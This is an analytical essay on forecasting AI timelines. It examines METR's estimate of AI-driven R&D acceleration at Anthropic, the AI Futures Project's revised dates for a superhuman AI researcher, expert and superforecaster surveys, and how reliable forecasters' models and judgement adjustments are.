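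Kwa assumed that each line of code was as valuable as before and that code was no more verbose. That is doubtful if agents write longer programs than people do, or if easier coding leads engineers to build things they once would have thought a waste of time. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Surveys and code counts don't measure how fast a company's models are improving. METR tried to estimate this directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training computation and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys and internal analyses. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

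METR's main calculation uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's finding that scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

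The confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR got estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x when it analysed the benchmarks in other ways, and 1.4x when it included models from other companies. The 1.4x estimate could mean that Anthropic has accelerated more than its rivals, or that Anthropic's own earlier models make a misleading baseline. METR listed the possibility that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. For example, if scores had risen by 10 points a year and then by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9x. If a more typical earlier pace was 13 points a year, it would be only about 1.5x.

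The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. METR included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a one-off jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate of progress.

Anthropic had published lower figures. Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5x from September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x from the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR said its own figure was higher than the 1.7x figure because it had data on newer models. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR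 calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In a separate post, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

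### How much of the acceleration AI caused

The pace could have increased for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that Anthropic's training computation didn't start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

AI progress has sped up before for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. These models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Companies achieved this with a new training method, before AI could contribute much to research. A similar new method at Anthropic could account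 for more of the recent acceleration than METR thinks.

Outsiders would need to see the evidence behind the 80% figure to judge it, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and say whether the conclusions depended on it. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

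Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

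METR's judgement deserves some weight because, according to Mowshowitz, the team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, gives the reasons: new improvements get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on growth in computation, so a large acceleration would need a remarkable increase in something else. Most of the project's staff came to believe that this had happened, though they still disagreed among themselves.

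### The revision of 10 November

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. Lifland and colleagues took METR's central figures to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. The calculation is roughly that a 1.9x acceleration is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that gain is about 0.7, which is added to the original speed of 1.

Their model had made this look very unlikely. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. He had also given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. By 10 November, they all thought SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

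They also calculated that a 1.7x acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had judged that the world was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Measured progress can't have changed that much in so short a time. Their estimate of how much AI helps with research had changed, and that quantity had also done worst when they first graded the scenario.

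The group then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | What it extends | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and learning from experiments, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's ratings of how much of its R&D work AI does | Late 2027 |
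| Uplift per ECI point | How much each extra point of capability adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in which AI improves its own software | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research taste method requires only that the pace of progress doubles and then stays constant. It gives July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. At that constant pace, a company makes two years' progress every year and reaches any fixed level of skill in half the time. The result therefore depends mostly on how good AI's research taste already is, which is hard to measure. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests this skill, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable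 answers. By contrast, recent models failed METR's test of designing useful AI evaluations.

The labour uplift method uses the staff's self-reports, which are probably too high, yet it gives the latest date in the table. The forecasters thought an exponential curve might be too cautious for this quantity. In the version based on ECI points, they inferred that each additional point had recently multiplied uplift by more than the previous one, and they extrapolated that trend. This gave December 2027 if the self-reports are accurate, and July if AI had provided no meaningful speedup until a year ago.

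Benjamin Todd has used Anthropic's automation ratings in the same way. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's estimate that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that the company could plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year.

### Filtering the model

For the last row of the table, the group kept its existing model and input ranges but discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of simulations have AI speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. The group kept the simulations close to 1.7x, and the dates when these reach SAR became the new forecast.

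The median date for SAR across these histories is February 2027. This is earlier than the date given by the simple extrapolation of research taste because, in the typical surviving history, AI's taste matches a median researcher's by September 2026, and further automation then speeds up progress. The group also tried keeping only histories with an acceleration of about 1.2x in May. That gave later dates, because in most of the histories that passed the first filter, the acceleration had grown faster than from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months.

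Filtering is a standard way to combine a model with new evidence, but it assumes that METR's estimate is correct. A forecaster who trusted Kokotajlo's August version would also have to consider that METR might be wrong. Suppose METR's estimate was ten times as likely under a true acceleration of at least 1.7x as under a lower one. The probability of at least 1.7x would then rise from 4% to 29%. Even if the estimate was 20 times as likely, the probability would rise only to 45%. To be fairly confident of 1.7x, the authors must have concluded that their model had given it too low a probability.

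That makes it odd to rely on the same model to predict what happens next. The surviving histories use inputs from the extreme end of the authors' guessed ranges, where the authors had little reason to choose values carefully. If the model failed to predict the acceleration because it leaves something out, the filter will select histories that reach 1.7x for the wrong reason, such as unusually good research taste. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions. They said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors.

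February 2027 is close, so the filtered forecast can soon be tested. If SAR hasn't arrived by that summer and nobody has deliberately slowed AI development, the forecast will have done badly, although the simple extrapolations could still be right.

### Doubts about the new dates

Most of the methods in the table give 2027, but they all rely on data from Anthropic, METR's estimate or the authors' judgement of both, so they shouldn't be counted as five or six separate pieces of evidence. If Anthropic's models have improved faster on benchmarks than at real research, most of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

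METR warned that the AECI consists of easily verified tasks and might overstate real improvement. Naam's comparison of benchmark trends with agents' success on everyday research also suggests this. METR also gave reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently and cases where AI's real-world effects had grown faster than the AECI.

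The estimate also depends on which figure forecasters take from METR's report. If they use the 1.4x from the analysis with other companies' models, and AI again caused 80% of the gain, AI's contribution is about 1.3x. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so that result would have been little surprise. Anthropic's internal data may justify preferring the higher figure, but the public can't see that data.

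Mowshowitz was surprised for the opposite reason, because he thought the acceleration had been obvious. He changed his own view only slightly. He argued that people who changed their forecasts a lot had probably made a mistake earlier, since staff at the AI companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. This is a fair criticism of anyone who ignored them. But METR's first developer study had given good reason to distrust employees' impressions, and an outside team's assessment, made with access to the data, is better evidence than more such impressions.

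### Whether the feedback sustains itself

An AI that doubles the pace of research once is very useful to its developer, but forecasts become much more dramatic if the faster research produces an AI that speeds up research again, and so on. In July 2026 METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

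In the growth model behind Davidson's compute-centric forecast, once AI does all the research, improvement in software efficiency *S* speeds up if *λ*, the benefit of extra research effort, is larger than *β*, the difficulty of finding further improvements. But researchers also need computation for experiments, and better software doesn't build data centres. If the AI's work has a weight of *a* in research effort and computation has the rest, then with a fixed amount of computation the growth rate is proportional to

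*S*^(*aλ* − *β*).

Progress speeds up by itself only if *aλ* is larger than *β*. With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.75, if experiments needed no computation, *a* would be 1 and each doubling of software efficiency would take 16% less time than the one before. If computation matters as much as the AI's work, *a* is 0.5 and each doubling takes 19% longer. The same difficulty in finding new ideas can therefore produce an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how far the AI's work can make up for limited computation.

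METR's doubling doesn't show whether *aλ* is larger than *β* at Anthropic, because people still do an important part of the research there. METR's interviewees said that AI mainly helps by assisting them, although there were signs that its fully autonomous contributions would soon become larger. As long as people do part of the research, progress can accelerate simply because AI takes over more tasks, even if *aλ* is smaller than *β*. That acceleration would fade once there was little left to automate, unless the company kept adding computation.

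METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training data or computation, including computation for experiments, would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This makes an early slowdown less likely. But METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it wasn't confident in its final view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view, so other researchers can't use it to estimate *a* or *β*.

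## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and their scores

The forecasts that moved to 2027 in November came from a few people using much the same data. Surveys ask hundreds or thousands of people for dates or probabilities and combine the answers. Respondents usually don't have to explain their answers. One may have extended METR's trend, while another may have thought about the question for a minute. A survey therefore measures pooled judgement without stating how the evidence leads to the date. If METR's doubling time changed, nobody could work out the survey's new date without asking everyone again.

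### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports their forecasts for two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

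The table shows the year by which the pooled forecast gives each milestone a 50% chance. The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. Yet the 2023 survey's dates for these two milestones are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The time needed for deployment would explain a long gap, but the survey told respondents to leave adoption out.

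The order of the questions may have affected the answers. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task".

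Asking for probabilities instead of years also made the forecasts later. A random half of the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone. The others gave the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence. The first group's forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, by 2040, and the second group's gave the same chance within 34 years, by 2057.

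Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers. Among respondents asked for years, the median answer was that the chance would reach 50% after 20 years. Among those asked for probabilities, the median answers were 30% after 20 years and 50% after 40. People who are unsure may find both "50% in 20 years" and "30% in 20 years" reasonable, and nobody had to choose between them because each respondent saw only one version of the question.

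AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. An average can hide how much people disagree. If half of a group were certain that full automation would arrive by 2080 and the other half were certain it wouldn't, the average would be 50%, a probability nobody in the group held. Adamczewski found something close to this pattern in the answers about occupations, with one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

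Adamczewski combined the two milestones into one forecast and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore support a headline year of 2047, 2073 or 2116. He had very little confidence that the median was better than the mean, but he strongly recommended showing the spread of opinion. A quarter of the experts gave a chance below 1% by 2048, and another quarter gave a chance above 60%.

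### Why the dates moved

The expected date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Forecasts for narrower achievements changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, and on average the expected dates moved only one year earlier. For 15 of 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, the 2023 respondents gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had.

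Researchers thus moved their forecasts for the end point much earlier, but not their forecasts for most of the steps towards it. They may have decided that fewer steps were necessary. They may also have reacted to the launch of ChatGPT and the open letters about AI risk that followed. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, but it collected the answers in December 2024, so they are already old. It sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts used to find people.

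Surveying mostly academics could make the forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Researchers who already worry about AGI may be more willing to spend time on a survey about it, which could make the dates earlier. In 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but people who answered may still have held different opinions from those who didn't.

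Respondents to a 2012–13 poll had already given an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050, as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports. The poll's definition was less demanding than AI Impacts', so the two results don't show that opinion has stayed the same.

Under easier definitions of AGI, some researchers think it already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, using a definition that requires AI only to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll was small and online, so the percentages are rough.

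### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to continue for three years. Every month the institute surveys AI scientists, people in industry and policy, economists and superforecasters, and it also surveys the general public. Because it returns to the same people, it can check whether individuals have changed their minds, which AI Impacts can't do because it surveys a new sample each time.

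Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of panelists' written explanations for their forecasts. They also found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the forecasts. The other half came from uncertainty within each expert's own answer, so a panel in full agreement would still give a wide range of dates.

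LEAP asked its panelists about AGI in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They also gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

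In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median arrival year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance that it will arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

News reports can easily omit that assumption. Multiplying by 80% gives the experts about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Their overall chance reaches 50% in about 2058, not 2050. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people.

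The question is also about when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after AGI arrives. The Cybernews poll shows that people already disagree about whether it has arrived.

An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute at first mistakenly reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. A forecaster who is 70% sure that progress will be slow may expect nearly every panelist to choose "slow", and so answer 95%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes this problem, though a commenter there defended asking about other people's views as a way to get more honest answers. The Institute corrected its report, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

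*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that even the "slow progress" option described something close to AGI by 2030, so respondents who expected much less had no suitable choice.

### Metaculus

Anyone can make a forecast on Metaculus and change it at any time. Its main AGI question requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do very well on a broad set of exam questions and programming problems. Another question, about "weakly general" AI, has easier criteria, including a school maths exam and an old video game.

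Unlike LEAP's definition, the Metaculus criteria don't require AI to beat professionals at their own jobs or to be affordable. But LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so an AI that could replace every lawyer and programmer might meet it and still fail the Metaculus criteria because it couldn't assemble a model car.

Metaculus's date for AGI moved more than two years later during 2025, to November 2033. That is about 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050, partly because the two forecasts are for different events. Metaculus also has no fixed panel, so its date can move when new people join, even if nobody changes their mind.

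### How short-run forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of AGI, but the same groups have also made short-run forecasts that can now be checked. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked researchers about 32 milestones, including writing school essays, which AI could do by 2023, and folding laundry, which it still couldn't. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts with events up to 2023 and judged them "just right" overall.

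Later forecasts more often underestimated how fast AI would progress. The superforecasters' answers that Hadshar put into Cotra's model came from a four-month tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The Institute, which ran and scored the tournament, picked out this result from 172 questions as especially surprising, so it does not show how the forecasters did on average.

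LEAP's forecasts also soon fell behind actual progress. The experts' median forecast was a score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

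In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's long-run rate and much slower than the recent one. But their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so even if the horizon reached eight hours at the start of 2030, it would have doubled only once every 29 months from the end of 2026. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown. It's also possible that many answered each question separately and never checked whether the answers were consistent, which using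 a model would have forced them to do.

Some forecasts of benchmark scores were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The median forecasts were also about right on RE-Bench and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified, but 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench. The comparison suggests that forecasters can get a year of progress roughly right, though the clear errors across the five benchmarks were all underestimates.

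### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table shows his main quantitative examples and adds the panel's medians from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Question | Forecasts | Result so far |
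|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

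Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and counts five formal forecasts he has made there. Three were within his stated ranges or on course to be, and two were much too low. He chose which comparisons to discuss and scored the forecasts himself. Several of the questions won't resolve until the end of December, and his forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue by then may turn out too high.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise, because he was thinking in percentage points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has gone from 2% to 4% should double again next.

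Five questions also provide less evidence than they seem to, because the results all depended on whether the fast trend continued. Suppose a forecaster gave the fast trend a 30% chance of continuing and based every forecast on the slower one. If the questions were independent, the chance of being too low on all five would be about 0.2%. If they all depended on the same trend, it would be 30%, so a sensible forecaster could easily have been too low on all five. Errors on a new benchmark are also likely to be in one direction. FrontierMath scores started at 2%, so they had far more room to rise than to fall.

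The company leaders' good result is hard to check because they made public statements, often vague ones, while LEAP's panelists answered fixed questions with numbers. Todd suggests that what the leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recalls Elon Musk's prediction in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. If a prediction is allowed three times its stated wait, Musk's could come true as late as the end of 2027 and still count as correct. Allowing that much delay makes optimists look accurate, especially if people mostly remember the predictions that came close.

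How superforecasters compare with experts may also change. Superforecasters were less accurate than experts in forecasting AI's performance on the Mathematical Olympiad, but in spring 2026 they expected both AGI and an eight-hour time horizon earlier than the experts did.

### From benchmarks to AGI

It's tempting to conclude that anyone who underestimated benchmarks must also be expecting AGI too late. That depends on how far AGI is from the benchmarks, which is a separate judgement. Suppose that in mid-2025 a panelist expected AI to reach nearly full marks on a mathematics benchmark in mid-2030 and to become AGI in mid-2050. AI then reaches nearly full marks in autumn 2026. The panelist could reasonably draw any of these conclusions:

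| Conclusion | New date for AGI |
|---|---|
| The benchmark was easier than it looked, and nothing else has changed | 2050 |
| AGI will still come 20 years after the benchmark | 2046 |
| All progress towards AGI is four times as fast as expected | 2031 |

The benchmark result alone can't show which explanation is right, but measures closer to everyday work provide some evidence. On LiveCodeBench Pro, AI scored nearly four times what experts had forecast, a year before the forecast date, while its share of work tasks was only about 40% higher than most people expected. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. These results fit the view that benchmarks had become easier relative to real work. But companies take time to adopt new tools, so AI use at work may also lag behind what AI can do.

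Forecasts about hypothetical AI capabilities can help to separate how fast AI is improving from how far it still has to go. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave this an 8% chance and AI forecasting experts 20%. In scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to only 18%. Apparently they thought that even AI that was very capable at research would face other obstacles, and a faster rise in METR's time horizon wouldn't change that opinion much.

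Economists also seem to expect economic change to lag far behind AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports on a survey of 69 economists and several other groups. Schubert points out that the economists expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, even if by 2030 AI outperformed top humans in research, coding and leadership and could do nearly all physical tasks. He doubts that they had fully absorbed the scenario or thought much about AI and growth. If he is right, their estimate of the lag may be as unreliable as other forecasters' estimates of the speed of AI progress.

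Superforecasters' records come mostly from questions that resolve within months or a few years, so those records don't settle whether AGI is still 20 years beyond today's benchmarks. That judgement has never had a comparable test.

LEAP's panelists have come to expect a somewhat larger impact from AI. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These changes are small given that benchmark results repeatedly exceeded the forecasts during those nine months, but they could be reasonable for people who never thought benchmarks were a good measure of how close AGI is.

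The Institute could ask panelists now when they would expect AGI if METR's 80% time horizon reached a working month by the end of 2027. If the horizon did reach a month by then, and panelists gave a much later date than they had before, they would have to explain what else had changed.

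## The forecaster's final judgement

Survey respondents can give a date without using a model. Forecasters who build models also use judgement as a final step, adjusting the model's output for whatever they think it gets wrong before they publish their own date. The AI Futures Project publishes both the model's output and the adjusted forecast, so readers can see how large the adjustments are.

| Forecaster | Model's output for Automated Coder | Final forecast | Main reason |
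|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median of late 2030 | Median of mid-2032 | Undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of data |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Median of late 2029 | Same median, wider spread | He trusted the model more than his intuition |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 70% by January 2030, nearly 90% by January 2035 | 60% and 80% | The model seemed too confident |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Median of December 2027 | Median of November 2027, slightly narrower spread | Comparison with *AI 2027*, and agreement between methods |

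### Whether anyone could check the reasons

Lifland expected that finding the model's remaining mistakes would, on balance, move the date later. Two past corrections support this. Fixing the April 2025 model had moved his median later by more than two years, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project removed an approximation that had also made Automated Coder arrive too early. But because of METR's November report, the group concluded that its model had been predicting dates that were too late.

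Lifland also cited his own record. One method in the April 2025 forecast gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published a median of 2030. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 post says he was glad he did, since 2030 now looked more accurate. He was comparing his adjustment with his own later opinion, which then changed. Eleven months later, Mowshowitz reports, he moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) from about 2030 to 2027. If SAR does arrive in 2027, December 2028 was probably too late for a superhuman coder, and 2030 was even less accurate.

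The model assumes that training data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland says data could hold progress back either more or less than this, but he guesses that including data in the model would lengthen timelines a bit, at least if companies can't fully rely on AI-generated data. Researchers could test this by measuring how much models gain from extra data of different kinds, though AI companies hold most of the evidence.

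In December 2025, by contrast, Kokotajlo's intuition gave an earlier date than the model. Intuitively, he expected events to unfold roughly as in *AI 2027* but a year or two later, with coding fully automated in 2028 or early 2029. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and kept the model's median. He also widened the spread, giving a 9% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it wouldn't arrive by 2050.

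By April his median was mid-2028, within the range his intuition had suggested. This was partly because he had lowered the required time horizon after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, so some of the intuition he had overruled now influenced an input to the model. Comparing a model's output with the final forecast therefore shows only part of the judgement involved.

Halstead's cut is the hardest to check because he gave only the total, with no separate figure for each consideration. He listed several things the model handled badly. Early results on AI's research taste suggested an earlier date, as did his higher expectations for spending on data centres. The date could be later if progress came to depend on making AI truthful and reliable, and if that proved slower than making it skilled. He also allowed for unknown problems, which he thought should move the median later.

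The model gave about a 70% chance of Automated Coder before 2030, 20% between 2030 and 2035, and 10% after that. Halstead's final figures were 60%, 20% and 20%. He moved ten points from before 2030 to after 2035, doubling the latter's probability.

Automated Coder can arrive only once, so when 2030 comes, the outcome won't show whether 60% or 70% was the better forecast. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 140 independent forecasts to distinguish a 60% rate from a 70% rate.

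### Choosing weights for the methods

In August 2026 each of the group's forecasters also weighted the three methods they used for Automated Coder by how much they trusted each one. The methods extend trends in task length, revenue and coding uplift. The model combined the three resulting distributions using each forecaster's weights.

The forecasters gave coding uplift the most weight, partly because its value at the Automated Coder milestone is easier to estimate. They also expected uplift minus 1 to grow more nearly exponentially with effective compute than the time horizon does, so projecting it depends less on guessing the shape of the curve. The time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, and it reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does.

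The weights a forecaster gives the methods affect the combined forecast only when the methods disagree. If uplift gives a 60% chance of Automated Coder by some date, task length 40% and revenue 50%, then putting half the weight on uplift and a quarter on each of the others gives 52.5%, while equal weights give 50%.

In August the three methods gave similar dates. This surprised the group, which took it as "a somewhat encouraging sign" that the forecast was robust. Kokotajlo, who described the methods' answers as independent, became slightly more confident in his own forecast.

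### How independent the methods were

The methods use different data but share most of the model. Each one sets only the capability level at which AI becomes an Automated Coder. For every method, the model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same projections of computing power and staff and the same assumptions about how AI speeds up research and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

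An example using the Epoch Capabilities Index shows what this agreement can miss. The example starts from the group's August figure of 161 points and uses three made-up thresholds.

| Threshold | At 15 points a year | At 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 181 points | 16 months | 8 months |
| 183 points | 17.6 months | 8.8 months |
| 185 points | 19.2 months | 9.6 months |

In both columns, the three dates are close together. If a forecaster assumes 15 points a year and the true pace is 30, all three are wrong by eight months or more, and the forecaster cannot detect the error by comparing them. Something like this may have happened in August, because Lifland and colleagues inferred an unexpected speedup from METR's report, and that speedup affects the shared part of the model.

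The value of agreement can be calculated if one knows how far the errors go together. Suppose that each of three forecasts has a typical error of *s* years and that every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*. The typical error of their average is

*s* × √((1 + 2*r*) ÷ 3).

If *s* is two years, averaging three forecasts with unrelated errors reduces the typical error to about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation *r* of 0.9, the typical error is still 1.9 years, so the second and third forecasts add almost no accuracy. Nobody can estimate *r* for these methods, because none of their dates for Automated Coder has been tested.

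The same people also chose the inputs for all three methods, so an unconscious preference for one date could have affected all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the result of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs. This makes the agreement in his version weaker evidence, even if he didn't adjust his inputs to fit.

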